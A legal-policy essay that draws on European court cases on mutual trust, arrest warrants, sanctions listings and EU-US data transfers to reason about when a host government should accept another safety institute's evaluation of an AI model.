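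In December 2012 the Strasbourg court refused to apply the presumption. A directive sets a result and leaves states to choose the means, so France may have had some discretion, but the judges put more weight on the French court's failure to refer the question to the Court of Justice. The Court of Justice had considered whether the reporting duty was compatible with a client's right to a fair trial, but never a lawyer's own right to confidential correspondence. The French court had therefore decided the matter without making full use of the European mechanism. Platon concludes in *Le juge administratif, les directives et la CEDH* that national judges must now follow the rules on references for their state to benefit from the presumption.

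France lost the presumption, and with it the easier test, but still won the case. The Strasbourg judges carried out the full review themselves and found the duty proportionate, mainly because it did not apply to lawyers defending clients in court and because lawyers sent their reports to the head of their bar, who could filter them. French lawyers therefore had to comply, as the London law firm Kingsley Napley explained in *French advocates, like any other European lawyers, must actively detect and report* (2013).

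In *Michaud*, the disclosure that mattered was a record showing that someone had examined the specific question at issue. Even a good institute's reputation can't show the result of a test it did not run. Under the *Michaud* approach, the host would not have to defer to the home institute on Heron's filters in the languages the institute left untested. The host would run its own test and might well find that the filters work.

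### *Avotiņš*: one presumption on top of another

Pēteris Avotiņš, a Latvian investment consultant, signed a document in 1999 acknowledging a debt of $100,000 to a Cypriot company. The company sued him in Cyprus. Somebody in Riga signed for the summons, but Johansen (2016) notes that the signature did not appear to match Avotiņš's name. The Cypriot court ruled against him in his absence in 2004, and he said he learned of the judgment only in 2006, when Latvia was already enforcing it. EU law allowed Latvian judges to refuse enforcement over a defective summons, unless the debtor had failed to challenge the judgment in Cyprus when he could. Avotiņš had not challenged it, and in January 2007 Latvia's Supreme Court ordered enforcement without asking whether he could have.

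Johansen identifies *Avotiņš v. Latvia* as the first case in which Strasbourg applied the *Bosphorus* presumption to mutual recognition. EU law required Latvia to presume that Cyprus had respected Avotiņš's rights, and the Strasbourg court presumed that EU law was adequate. Each body could therefore end up relying on a check that another body was supposed to have made. To limit this danger, the judges said that national courts should give full effect to mutual recognition but must examine "a serious and substantiated complaint" of a manifest deficiency that EU law cannot remedy.

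In *Avotiņš v. Latvia* (2016), the European Court of Human Rights found no violation, by sixteen votes to one. The Latvian court had not referred the case to Luxembourg, but Avotiņš had not asked it to and had raised no specific argument about the regulation, so the presumption still applied. The judges called it "regrettable" that the Latvian court had not addressed the burden of proof, and said that such automatic reasoning could in theory rebut the presumption. According to Johansen, the court had never come closer to finding a manifest deficiency. Avotiņš lost because Cypriot law had given him a realistic chance to have the judgment set aside, and he had done nothing for more than seven months after learning of it.

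The judges in the majority disagreed about how serious the failure was. Lemmens and Briede, in their *Joint Concurring Opinion*, saw no shortcoming in the Latvian proceedings. Sajó (2016), the only dissenter, pointed out in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Sajó* that international cooperation is not among the reasons for which the Convention lets states limit rights. He accepted that a state need not investigate another state's judgments on its own initiative, but he thought it should properly review a person's plausible claim that the other state ignored their rights. He also observed that the Court of Justice never had an opportunity to protect Avotiņš.

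Sajó's last point is hard to answer, because the majority counted a mechanism in the EU's favour even though it had played no part in the case. Something similar could happen among safety institutes. If the host accepts Heron's test because of the home institute's reputation, and a third government then relies on the host's acceptance, three governments will have approved one evaluation that only its makers have examined. A host that passes on a recognised result therefore has to disclose whether it checked anything itself.

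### Two prisoners and three square metres

The presumption was finally rebutted in 2021, in a case about the size of a prison cell. A Romanian court had sentenced Codrut Moldovan to seven and a half years for trafficking six people and forcing them to beg. He was living in France, and Romania requested his surrender under a European arrest warrant. Moldovan told the French judges that Romanian prisons were inhumane and cited Strasbourg judgments about the prisons where Romania was likely to hold him.

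The French judges asked Romania for details. Romania replied that the man would have 2–3 square metres of personal space, including the bed and furniture. The Strasbourg minimum in a shared cell is three square metres. The French judges changed this to "at least 2-3 sq. m" in their judgment and allowed the surrender.

In *Bivolaru and Moldovan v. France* (2021), the Strasbourg court held that the presumption applied because the Court of Justice had already laid down in *Aranyosi* how judges must handle such a risk. It also held that Moldovan had rebutted the presumption. The French judges had a figure that pointed strongly to a violation. Romania's other promises used stock language, and the French judges could not remove the risk by recommending that any other prison be at least as good. France had to pay Moldovan €5,000 in damages. Julié and Fauvarque (2021) describe this as the court's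 first finding that a state had violated the ban on torture and inhuman treatment by executing such a warrant.

Gregorian Bivolaru, the other applicant, led a yoga movement and had fled to Sweden, which recognised him as a refugee before Romania joined the EU. A Romanian court later convicted him of sexual activity with a minor, and France handed him over. He argued that his refugee status should have prevented the surrender. The Court of Justice had never decided that question, and France's Court of Cassation had refused to refer it. As in *Michaud*, the presumption therefore did not apply, and the Strasbourg judges reviewed the matter in full. They found no violation, because the French courts had asked Sweden about his status and carefully examined the risk of persecution.

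Bivolaru also complained about prison conditions, and on that point the presumption did apply. He lost because he had told the French judges only that torture was routine in Romania. Moldovan, who faced the same prison system in the same year, succeeded with better evidence, having named the prisons and produced judgments about them.

Callewaert takes the use of the presumption here as a sign of how much Strasbourg trusts the EU to protect rights. The European Court of Human Rights has not abandoned the presumption, and it lists *Willems v. the Netherlands* from November 2021 as a further application. But the case is at least as instructive about the limits of assurances. Romania's promise failed because of a number that Romania itself had disclosed. If a home institute reports only "robust safeguards", the host nation has nothing to compare with a threshold. If it reports that Heron's filters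 let through 4 of 100 dangerous requests, the host can decide whether four is too many. The host must then read the figure honestly, which the French judges did not do. Challengers also need a source of evidence. Moldovan could draw on years of published judgments about Romanian prisons, but few people outside a safety institute have anything comparable about its tests.

### *Kadi*: why the court would not defer to the Security Council

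On 17 October 2001, five weeks after the September 11 attacks, a UN Sanctions Committee added Yassin Abdullah Kadi to its list of people associated with Osama bin Laden, Al-Qaida and the Taliban. The Committee has the same fifteen member states as the Security Council. Two days later the EU froze Kadi's funds. Nobody gave him the evidence against him or a hearing, so he could not answer the accusation.

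The EU's lower court, now called the General Court, largely ruled against Kadi in 2005. It held that it could not review a measure that only carried out a Security Council resolution, except for compliance with *jus cogens*, the few rules of international law that no state may set aside. The Court of Justice overturned that judgment on 3 September 2008. It said it was reviewing the European regulation, not the UN resolution, whose force in international law was unaffected. But it held that every EU act had to respect fundamental rights, and that an international agreement could not remove that requirement.

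The European Commission had proposed a version of the "as long as" formula, arguing that the judges should not intervene as long as the UN gave listed people an acceptable opportunity to be heard. Since 2006 a listed person had been able to write to a *focal point*, an office in the UN secretariat that passed requests on to governments. The Committee decided by consensus, so a single member could block removal from the list. The person could not appear before it or send a lawyer, and had no right to the reasons or the evidence. The judges considered this procedure diplomatic and clearly lacking the guarantees of a court.

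Advocate General Miguel Poiares Maduro, who advised the judges, had suggested that the answer might have been different if the UN had had an independent tribunal. The judges did not go that far, but they gave the defects of the UN procedure as a reason for refusing immunity, and many lawyers took this to mean that the court might defer to a better procedure. The ruling is closer to *Bosphorus* than it first appears, because the organisation Strasbourg deferred to had courts, while the UN offered people like Kadi none. Sajó remarked in 2016 that he could see no presumption of equivalent protection for the UN Charter like the one the EU enjoyed.

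The court did not require the EU to warn people before freezing their funds, because they could then move the money. The EU did have to give its reasons when it imposed the freeze or as soon as possible afterwards. The court let the freeze on Kadi's funds continue for up to three months to give the EU time to correct the violations.

### Reasons, and then evidence

The Commission obtained a short summary of reasons from the Sanctions Committee and sent it to Kadi, who replied in detail. In November 2008 it put him back on the list, still without showing him any evidence. The General Court annulled the new listing in 2010, and on 18 July 2013 the Court of Justice rejected appeals by the Commission, the Council of the EU and Britain.

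Under the second judgment, an authority that wants to rely on somebody else's finding must give the person concerned the reasons, listen to the reply, and consider carefully and impartially whether the reasons still hold. If they look doubtful, it may have to ask the Sanctions Committee for more information. In court, the authority must show that the reasons are well founded, and the person does not have to prove his innocence. The judges then check whether the decision rests on "a sufficiently solid factual basis". One reason is enough to uphold the decision if it is serious and the evidence supports it.

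The judges accepted none of the summary's allegations about Kadi. They found one, that firms he owned in Albania had passed money to extremists, too vague because it did not name the firms, identify the extremists or give dates. The others were specific enough for him to answer. One was that he held shares in a Sarajevo bank where people "may have" planned an attack on an American facility in Saudi Arabia. Kadi denied any involvement, and the authorities produced no evidence to support the claim.

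The Court of Justice was slightly more lenient here than the General Court. It did not treat the Commission's failure to hand over evidence it had never possessed as a violation in itself. But if an authority cannot produce evidence, the judges will decide on what remains. This is probably the most useful idea in *Kadi* for a host government, which need not demand the home institute's whole file on Heron before accepting a result. If someone then challenges the result with a detailed argument, the host must either get the supporting material or stop relying on the claim. The disclosure required under *Kadi* is about the individual decision, rather than the system as in *Bosphorus*.

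### Secret material

In Kadi, the court accepted that authorities may have to withhold some evidence from a suspected terrorist, such as evidence from informers or intercepted calls. But the authority cannot use secrecy as a reason to withhold it from the judges, who decide whether the secrecy is justified. If it isn't, the authority can either disclose the evidence to the suspect or do without it. If it is, the judges look for a compromise, such as giving him a summary, and consider how far his inability to answer the evidence reduces its weight.

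In *ZZ*, decided a month earlier, the same court held that a man whom Britain had excluded on security grounds must at least learn the essence of the case against him, even if the evidence stayed secret. Britain used *special advocates* in such cases. These are security-cleared lawyers who see the secret material and argue for the person, but generally may not discuss it with him afterwards. They can challenge weak inferences, but they generally can't ask him for facts that might rebut the evidence, such as where he was on a particular day.

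The General Court's rules of procedure have included detailed provisions for handling secret security material since 2015. These provisions do not solve the difficulty in *Kadi*, where European judges could not inspect the evidence because no party to the case held it. It belonged to governments that had never given it to the Commission.

Safety institutes would face both problems. The home institute has good reason not to publish 300 hard virology questions, but the host could send two or three cleared specialists to read them, rerun a sample and report whether the 62% result is sound. They would be better placed than a special advocate, because they could test the evidence as well as argue about it. If the home institute turns them away, or the developer's contract forbids the visit, the host should treat the result as unsupported, however respectable its source.

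### What the UN changed

In December 2009, fifteen months after the first *Kadi* judgment, the Security Council created an Ombudsperson for the Al-Qaida and Taliban list. Kimberly Prost, a Canadian judge, took up the post in 2010. The Ombudsperson gathers information from governments, meets the listed person, and reports to the Sanctions Committee on whether there is still a reasonable and credible basis for the listing.

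At first the Committee could ignore the report, and any member could still block a removal. In June 2011 the Security Council changed the rules so that if the Ombudsperson recommends removal, the name comes off after 60 days unless the whole Committee agrees to keep it or a member refers the matter to the Council. Kadi used the procedure, and the Committee removed his name in October 2012, nine months before he finally won in court in Luxembourg.

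The Court of Justice said in 2013 that the UN procedure, even with these improvements, did not provide effective judicial protection. The Ombudsperson can see classified material only if governments choose to share it. The permanent members of the Security Council keep a veto over any case that reaches them. The office also covers only one list, which now includes Islamic State as well as Al-Qaida but no longer the Taliban. People under other UN sanctions still have to use the focal point, though the Council strengthened it in 2024.

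*Kadi* was only one cause of these reforms. Before the judgment, the Security Council had already created the focal point and, in June 2008, decided to publish summaries of its reasons. Courts elsewhere were objecting too, and a Canadian judge condemned the listing procedure in 2009. But the Luxembourg judgments went beyond criticism and threatened enforcement. If European courts kept annulling the freezes, listed people could move their money through one of the world's largest financial systems. The Security Council needed Europe to carry out its orders, so it had to offer concessions. A host that refuses to recognise an AI evaluation has that kind of leverage only if the developer or the home government badly wants access to the host's market.

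## Trust between equals: European arrest warrants and asylum transfers

The courts in the earlier cases had to decide whether to trust a body that claimed authority over them or their governments. Two safety institutes would face a different problem, since neither can give the other orders. EU member states are in much the same position when one asks another to hand over a suspect or take back an asylum seeker.

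Under a *European arrest warrant*, a court in one member state asks a court in another to arrest someone and hand them over for trial or to serve a sentence. The issuing state is the home jurisdiction, and the arresting state is the host. A 2002 EU law introduced the warrant to replace complicated and often slow extradition between member states. The host court should decide within 10 days if the person agrees to go, and otherwise within 60 days of the arrest, plus 30 more if needed. It may refuse only on grounds listed in the law, which do not include distrust of the home state's courts or prisons. According to the law's preamble, the EU may suspend the system for a whole member state only if the European Council of heads of government finds a serious and persistent breach of the EU's basic values.

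The Court of Justice (CJEU) defended this arrangement in *Opinion 2/13* (2014), which blocked a draft agreement for the EU to join the European Convention on Human Rights. The Convention could have obliged member states to check one another's record on rights even where EU law required them to trust each other, and *The EU's Accession to the ECHR* notes that the draft made no allowance for that trust. The judges held that a member state may not demand more protection from another than EU law requires. It also may not check, "save in exceptional cases", whether the other state has respected EU rights in a specific case. They thought an area without internal borders depended on this.

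The ban on checking is stricter than an ordinary presumption, because a court can look for evidence against a presumption. An equivalent rule for AI would forbid the host from rerunning even ten of Heron's 300 virology questions without an exceptional reason.

### Greece and the first exceptions

By 2014 the courts had already found one exceptional case, which concerned asylum transfers. An EU regulation makes one member state responsible for each asylum claim, often the state where the applicant entered the EU, and allows other states to send the applicant there. In 2009 Belgium sent an Afghan man back to Greece, where the authorities held him in a crowded detention centre and then left him to live in a park.

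In January 2011 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Greece over its treatment of an asylum seeker, and against Belgium for sending him there. *MSS v Belgium And Greece* found that the transfer had exposed him to the detention and living conditions in Greece. Belgium had assumed that Greece would treat him properly, although the UN refugee agency had written to the Belgian minister asking for a halt to such transfers. Belgium could not rely on the court's presumption of equivalent protection, because the EU's Dublin Regulation left it free to examine the asylum claim itself.

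In *N.S.* that December, the Court of Justice considered the same regulation. Another Afghan had reached Britain after Greece arrested him and expelled him to Turkey, where he escaped from detention. Britain asked Greece to take charge of his claim. Greece did not answer in time, and vLex's *NS v Secretary of State for the Home Department* records that its silence counted as acceptance under the regulation.

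In *N.S.*, the court ruled out a *conclusive* presumption that member states respect asylum seekers' rights, according to its summary, *An asylum seeker may not be transferred to a Member State* (2011). A state must not transfer an asylum seeker if it "cannot be unaware" of systemic deficiencies in the receiving state that create a real risk of inhuman treatment (European Database of Asylum Law, *Joined cases of N.S. v United Kingdom and M.E. v Ireland*). The transferring state therefore cannot escape responsibility by ignoring published evidence, but minor breaches of asylum rules are not enough to stop a transfer.

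### Two steps for prisons

Pál Aranyosi was 18 and living in Bremerhaven with his mother when German police arrested him in January 2015. Hungary wanted to try him for burgling a house and a school. The Bremen prosecutor asked which prison would hold him, because the European Court of Human Rights and Council of Europe inspectors had found serious overcrowding in Hungarian prisons. Three months later, a Hungarian prosecutor replied without naming a prison, writing that detention was not inevitable and that Hungarian law offered equivalent safeguards based on European values.

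Robert Căldăraru's case raised the same problem. Romania wanted him back to serve a year and eight months for driving without a licence, and it could not say which prison would hold him either. The Bremen court asked the Court of Justice whether it could refuse both warrants or insist on assurances.

The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2016), known as *Aranyosi and Căldăraru*, set out a two-step test with a request for information between the steps. The ruling came less than four months after Germany's constitutional court had used its identity reserve to stop an extradition to Italy.

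The host court first looks for deficiencies in the home state's prison system. It needs evidence that is "objective, reliable, specific and properly updated", such as judgments of international courts or reports by Council of Europe or UN bodies. The deficiencies may affect the whole system, certain prisons or certain groups of people. They do not justify a refusal by themselves, since a country with overcrowded prisons may still be able to hold a particular person in decent conditions.

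The host court must then ask the home court how it plans to hold this person, and may set a deadline. The home court must answer, with help from its government if necessary. The host court can also ask who inspects the prisons.

At the second step, the host court decides whether there are substantial grounds to believe that this person will face a real risk of inhuman treatment. If so, it postpones the surrender. If it cannot rule out the risk within a reasonable time, it must decide whether to end the procedure. Meanwhile, it may not detain the person indefinitely.

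When Greece failed to reply about the asylum seeker, the regulation counted its silence as consent to the transfer. Under *Aranyosi*, by contrast, once a challenger has solid evidence of a general problem, a home state that does not reply delays its own warrant and may lose it. Bion's *Court of Justice of the European Union clarifies application of EU rules* reports a later ruling on prison conditions that also bars the host from weighing the risk against the benefits of cooperation.

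### Artur Celmer and the Polish courts

Some prisons are better than others, so a home state can promise to hold the person in a better one. The test became much harder to apply when the defect was in the courts.

Irish police arrested Artur Celmer in May 2017 on three Polish warrants, mainly for drug trafficking. He argued that Poland's changes to its judiciary had left him no chance of a fair trial. In the High Court, Ms Justice Aileen Donnelly agreed that Poland had breached the rule of law, partly because its justice minister was now also the chief prosecutor and could discipline court presidents. She asked the Court of Justice whether she still had to examine the risk to Celmer himself. If the whole system had lost its independence, perhaps no Polish court could credibly guarantee him a fair trial.

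In *Minister for Justice and Equality (Deficiencies in the System of Justice)* (July 2018), known as *LM*, the Court of Justice extended the exception beyond inhuman treatment to the "essence" of the right to a fair trial, which includes an independent court. *Mutual trust, essence and federalism* describes this as novel because the right to a fair trial, unlike the ban on inhuman treatment, is not absolute.

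But the judges kept the second step, so Donnelly had to find out whether the defects affected the courts that would try Celmer. If they did, she had to consider his personal situation, the alleged offence and the circumstances of the case, and ask Poland for any information she lacked. The European Commission had already proposed that the EU formally recognise a clear risk to the rule of law in Poland. The judges called this proposal particularly relevant to the first step but held that it could not replace the second. Courts could refuse Polish warrants automatically only if the European Council found a serious and persistent breach and the member states' ministers then suspended the system for Poland.

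Donnelly questioned the Polish authorities and in November 2018 ordered Celmer's surrender. She found that the systemic defects did not by themselves create a real risk of a "flagrant denial" of a fair trial. According to The Irish Times' *Supreme Court to decide on extradition of wanted Polish man*, she also said her reading of *LM* was not so "clear cut" that it was beyond argument, and she encouraged an appeal. Celmer stayed in custody while he waited for the appeal.

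In the Supreme Court, the Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission argued for a lower threshold, under which a real risk of any breach of the EU Charter right to a fair trial would be enough. Mr Justice Donal O'Donnell would not accept this without the "clearest guidance" from the EU Court of Justice, according to Irish Legal News' *Supreme Court*. He acknowledged that systemic defects could in theory be bad enough to require refusal, but read *LM* as meaning that Poland's were not.

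The court unanimously dismissed the appeal in November 2019, two and a half years after the arrest. The Irish Times' *Extradition ordered of Polish man in controversial landmark case* reports that O'Donnell found "clear evidence" of a loss of independence even at the level of court that would try Celmer. Poland's deputy justice minister had publicly called Celmer a "dangerous criminal". O'Donnell found the remark worrying but noted that a representative of the Polish court had discounted it and that nobody had suggested a jury would hear the case. He also said the test was "not easy to apply". About 45 other cases in Ireland were waiting for the result.

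### Amsterdam tries again

By 2020 a court in Amsterdam thought judicial independence in Poland had deteriorated enough to drop the second step. Polish judges now risked punishment by a disciplinary chamber of the Supreme Court whose own independence was in doubt. The Amsterdam court had two Polish warrants before it, one for L, a suspected drug trafficker, and one for P, who had part of a sentence left to serve for threats and ill-treatment. The Amsterdam judges asked the Polish court that had issued L's warrant about the chamber, and it told them to ask the Supreme Court. They asked the Supreme Court through Eurojust, the EU's agency for cooperation between prosecutors, and got no answer.

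The Amsterdam judges argued that *LM* did not cover a country whose laws no longer guaranteed independent courts. In Poland, they reasoned, everyone who appeared before a court was at risk, whatever their personal circumstances.

In *L and P* (2020), the Court of Justice disagreed. Systemic defects, "however serious", do not necessarily affect every decision, so they should make a host court more vigilant but cannot excuse it from the second step. The Court also noted that if no Polish court counted as a court, Polish judges could not refer questions to Luxembourg. That would have stopped referrals from the judges who were using EU law to resist their government.

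The Amsterdam court then applied both steps, allowing P's surrender in January 2021 and refusing L's in February. The Court of Amsterdam's *International Legal Assistance Division decides against surrender of a Polish accused* (2021) explains that at least two judges in the courts that would handle L's case, one of them a court president, faced disciplinary proceedings. Poland had answered only some of the Amsterdam court's questions. L's case had also drawn attention from politicians and journalists, and the chief prosecutor had discussed it in a memorandum to every prosecutor in the country.

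After *L and P*, the Amsterdam court went back to the Court of Justice in September 2021 to ask about Polish judges nominated by a politically controlled council. In February 2022 the Court of Justice again kept both steps of its test.

### Is the second step too hard?

Critics say the second step is nearly impossible to prove when the defect is in the courts. The suspect has to predict how unfamiliar judges will behave at a future trial. Judges who fear for their careers may not need instructions, so the pressure on them can leave no evidence. The request for information also goes to the same system whose independence is in question.

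The Irish and Dutch results support the critics. Celmer proved that the defects reached his trial court and that a minister had attacked him by name, but he still lost. L won partly because his challenge had made him well known in Poland. A less well-known man facing the same judges on the same charge would have had a weaker case, even though the judges would have had just as much reason to fear the disciplinary chamber.

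The Court of Justice replied that refusing every Polish warrant would let anyone wanted in Poland avoid trial by moving to another member state, even in cases where politicians had no interest. It also held that national judges who refused every warrant would in effect suspend the system themselves, a decision EU law reserves for political bodies.

The argument about impunity is strong, because a Dutch court usually cannot try someone for a burglary in Poznań. The argument about political bodies is much weaker, because one friendly government can block the European Council's finding, which requires unanimity among all states except the accused. The European Council never made the finding against Poland, and the Commission ended the procedure in 2024.

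The second step works well for prisons because conditions vary, and information about one cell can settle the matter. But a threat to discipline judges affects every judge, so examining one trial will probably reveal little that the first step has not already established.

### From one person to one model

Recognition of AI evaluations could follow the same order. Suppose an official audit finds that the home institute skipped prompt tuning in a third of last year's tests. The audit is objective evidence of a systemic defect, but Heron's test may have been one of the sound ones, so the host asks for the logs. If they show that the institute tuned its prompts on separate questions, the host can accept the 62%. If no logs arrive, it can postpone recognition, as under *Aranyosi*.

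This second step should be easier to prove for a model than for a person. Celmer could not test the fairness of his Polish trial in advance, but a host with access to Heron can rerun 30 questions in a few days. The host has to use the same version, however, because a company may update a model or change its filters after the test, so a finding about Heron in March may not hold in June.

If the defect is political, the second step has the same problem as it did in Poland. Ministers might press the home institute to be lenient with domestic companies' models, yet the logs for Heron might look normal. The host would do better to stop relying on the institute's safety conclusions about any of those companies' models, without demanding proof for each one. It could still use raw scores that it had reproduced.

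The impunity argument has less force for AI evaluations. A host that refuses an evaluation can test the model itself or keep it off the market for the time being, much as Britain could examine an asylum claim instead of sending the applicant to Greece. The argument still applies to a host that can do neither, because if the model is available there anyway, rejecting the home evaluation removes the public's only safeguard.

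It is less clear who would challenge a flawed AI safety test. Celmer and L had lawyers and good reason to look for defects in Poland's courts. Heron's developer wants the host to accept a favourable test, and the people a bad test would endanger may never hear of it. The host's institute or outside researchers would have to find the evidence for the first step, which they cannot do if the host has stopped testing.

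The EU's presumption also rests on a shared body of law and a common court, and the Court of Justice has not extended it to outsiders. In *Alchaster* (2024), which concerned warrants from Northern Ireland after Britain had left the EU, the Court held that the EU's trade agreement with Britain did not create the same trust. Irish judges therefore had to assess the suspect's own risk without first looking for a systemic defect. The members of NAAIMES have no common court and no treaty obliging them to trust one another's tests, so a host among them has more reason to start with the individual model, as the Irish judges did with the suspect.

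## EU data transfers to the United States: the Schrems cases

The EU does not presume that it can trust non-member countries, but it can decide to trust a particular country's law on a particular subject. The hardest example concerns personal data that companies send to the United States, where intelligence agencies may obtain it. Here the EU is the host jurisdiction and the United States is the home jurisdiction. The EU has recognised American data protection three times since 2000, and the Court of Justice has twice struck down that recognition.

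### How an adequacy decision works

EU law generally lets companies send personal data abroad only if the data stays protected. The simplest route is an *adequacy decision*, in which the European Commission finds that a country protects personal data well enough. Companies can then send data there without adding special terms to their contracts. *Cross-Border 'Data Adequacy' Frameworks under GATS Article VII* (Saluste, 2025) counted 15 jurisdictions with such decisions, including Japan and the Faroe Islands. Some decisions cover only certain organisations in a country. Canada's applies to commercial organisations, and the American ones have applied only to companies that sign up to a set of privacy principles.

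Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), before the European Commission decides that a foreign country protects personal data adequately, it must examine the country's privacy rules, its respect for the rule of law, the remedies open to individuals and the independence of its regulators. The Commission negotiates with the foreign government, but the decision is the EU's alone, and a committee of member states must approve it. The Commission must then monitor the country continuously and review the decision at least every four years. If protection declines, the Commission can amend, suspend or repeal the decision. It must then consult the foreign government, which has no legal means of challenging the withdrawal, according to *Equivalence as Emerging Principle of EU External Relations Law*.

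That essay treats adequacy as part of a wider EU practice. Since the financial crisis of 2007–2009, the Commission has also decided, one activity at a time, whether other countries' financial rules are equivalent to the EU's. It has used this power for purposes other than financial stability. In 2019 it let its recognition of Swiss stock exchanges lapse, and many saw this as retaliation for Switzerland's failure to approve a broader agreement with the EU. If a host withdrew recognition of AI evaluations during a trade dispute, other governments would have reason to doubt its motives the next time it cited safety.

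### Safe Harbour and "essentially equivalent"

The EU's first decision on data transfers to the United States, Safe Harbour, dates from 2000. Companies certified that they followed its privacy principles, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, could act against those that then violated them. But national security and law enforcement requirements took precedence whenever they conflicted with the principles.

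In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), revealed how much data American agencies could collect. The Commission began a review of Safe Harbour, as Azoulai (2016) recounts in *Institutionalizing personal data protection in times of institutional distrust*, but left it in force. Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, complained to the data protection regulator in Ireland, where Facebook has its European subsidiary. He argued that American law did not protect his Facebook data from the agencies. The regulator refused to investigate because the Commission had already found American protection adequate.

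In *Schrems* (2015), the CJEU held that a national regulator could not refuse to examine a complaint just because an adequacy decision was in place. Only the CJEU can declare such a decision invalid, but there must be a way to bring serious doubts about it before a national court, which can refer them to the CJEU. Recognition therefore stays binding until the CJEU removes it, but a single user can start that process.

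The judges also ruled that "adequate" protection in another country means protection that is "essentially equivalent" to the EU's, though not necessarily identical, and that works in practice. Germany's constitutional court had set a similar standard in 1986, but it presumed equivalence. The Commission has to establish equivalence before any data can be transferred under its decision, and the Court of Justice reviews that finding strictly.

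After finding equivalence, the Commission must check periodically whether it still holds, and must check at once when evidence casts doubt on it. If a complaint leads a court to review the validity of the Commission's decision, the court must also consider what has happened since the decision was adopted.

The judges struck down the Commission's Safe Harbour decision because the Commission had never found that American law itself ensured adequate protection. It had assessed the companies' principles, which did not bind the intelligence agencies, so the judges did not examine those principles. A host could make the same mistake with Heron if it recognised a test of the company's content filters without asking whether the home government could secretly order the company to switch them off.

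### Privacy Shield and the second *Schrems* case

The Commission adopted a replacement, Privacy Shield, in July 2016. This time the US government gave written assurances about its surveillance and appointed an Ombudsperson in the State Department to handle complaints from Europeans.

But Facebook also relied on *standard contractual clauses*, Commission-approved terms under which a foreign recipient promises to protect the data. Schrems revised his complaint to challenge transfers made under these clauses. The Irish regulator took the matter to the Irish High Court on 31 May 2016, according to the Data Protection Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum on the Litigation concerning Standard Contractual Clauses ('SCCs')*, and the High Court referred it to the CJEU. In *Data Protection Commissioner v Facebook Ireland Ltd, Maximillian Schrems* (2020), the CJEU found two defects in Privacy Shield.

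One problem was the scale of the surveillance. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets American agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant. A special court approved the surveillance programmes as a whole but did not check whether the agencies had properly chosen each target. Under a separate presidential order, the NSA could also intercept data on its way to the United States, for instance from undersea cables, without court approval. The judges held that American law did not limit either kind of collection to what was strictly necessary, so it failed the EU's proportionality test.

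The other defect was the lack of redress, because Europeans could not go to American courts to enforce the limits on surveillance. The Ombudsperson was no substitute, because she reported to the Secretary of State, had no special protection against dismissal and could not give binding orders to the intelligence agencies.

The judgment took effect on 16 July 2020, the day the Court gave it. The more than 5,000 companies that had signed up to Privacy Shield could no longer lawfully receive European data on that basis. The data mostly kept flowing anyway. The GDPR allows some transfers without an adequacy decision, such as those needed to book a hotel, and the CJEU's *The Court of Justice invalidates Decision 2016/1250* (2020) announced that the standard clauses were still valid. Companies that used the clauses now had to check whether American law allowed the recipient to comply with them.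 If it did not, and extra safeguards could not solve the problem, they had to stop the transfers.

This result was awkward because the same agencies could reach the same data under either arrangement. The Court had in effect moved the assessment of American intelligence law from the Commission to thousands of companies much less able to make it. The Irish regulator did not order Facebook's parent company, Meta, to suspend its transfers until May 2023, when it also fined the company €1.2 billion. The Commission adopted a third adequacy decision before the deadline for suspending them.

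Still, having another legal route made it easier for the judges to end recognition without warning. A host that might reject Heron's evaluation also needs a fallback, such as limiting supply to vetted laboratories while its own institute tests the model.

### The repairs of 2022 and 2023

President Biden's Executive Order 14086 of October 2022 addressed the two defects. It requires American agencies to limit their surveillance to what is necessary and proportionate for a list of permitted objectives. It also set up a two-stage complaints procedure. A European complains through a national regulator, without having to prove that anyone spied on them, and a civil liberties officer in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence investigates. The complainant can then appeal to a new Data Protection Review Court, whose judges come from outside the government.

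These judges can see classified files, and their decisions bind the agencies. A special advocate argues the complainant's side. Complainants learn only that the court either found no violation or ordered a remedy, not which of the two. This is much less than Kadi was entitled to know about the case against him.

The executive branch created this court through the executive order and a Justice Department regulation, not through an act of Congress. Christakis, Propp and Swire explain why in *No, Trump v. Slaughter does not undo the EU-US data-transfer redress mechanism*. American federal courts hear only people who can show a concrete injury, which many targets of secret surveillance could not do. A statute setting up a separate court would almost certainly have led to litigation over its judges' protection from dismissal. The regulation still binds the government, because the US Supreme Court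 held in *United States v. Nixon*, the Watergate case, that the executive must obey such a regulation while it remains in force.

noyb's *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*, from the campaign group that Schrems founded, objects that the "court" sits inside the Justice Department and that a president can change the order at any moment. Christakis and his co-authors answer that the department can repeal the regulation only through a public procedure with reasons. Both points are sound, and they leave the EU with a guarantee that one president gave and another can withdraw, though probably not unnoticed. The Commission accepted the arrangement on 10 July 2023 in its third adequacy decision, the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, and made the decision depend on these American rules staying in place.

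### *Latombe* and the appeal

Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the new decision. Allioui (2025) notes in *The General Court of the European Union upholds the Data Privacy Framework* that he also sits on the board of France's data protection authority but sued in his personal capacity. The General Court dismissed his case on 3 September 2025.

The judges were satisfied with the rules on appointing and dismissing members of the review court. They thought the content of those guarantees mattered more than whether a statute or an executive regulation contained them. They also held that American agencies need no independent approval before collecting data in bulk, because a court can review the collection afterwards.

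The court assessed the decision as of July 2023, when the Commission adopted it, so Latombe could not rely on later events in Washington, which the Commission was responsible for monitoring. Nash (2025) judged in *The European Commission's Rejection of Latombe* that the ruling left the Framework politically fragile.

Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice on 31 October 2025. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-703/25 P* (2025) lists his four grounds. He argues that the review court's judges are not independent enough and that a proper court needs a basis in law, which an executive regulation does not provide. He also argues that bulk collection needs prior approval, and that the president should not be able to change its permitted purposes in secret. The United States is a party to the case, and the Court has let Microsoft support the Commission, according to ServerNews'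 *Microsoft поможет Еврокомиссии отстоять механизм передачи данных из ЕС в США* (2026).

### A watchdog with one member

The Commission also relied on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), an American body that checks whether intelligence agencies respect people's rights. Executive Order 14086 gave it a role in reviewing whether the agencies follow the new limits and whether the complaints procedure works. Its members can read classified material that no European regulator can demand to see.

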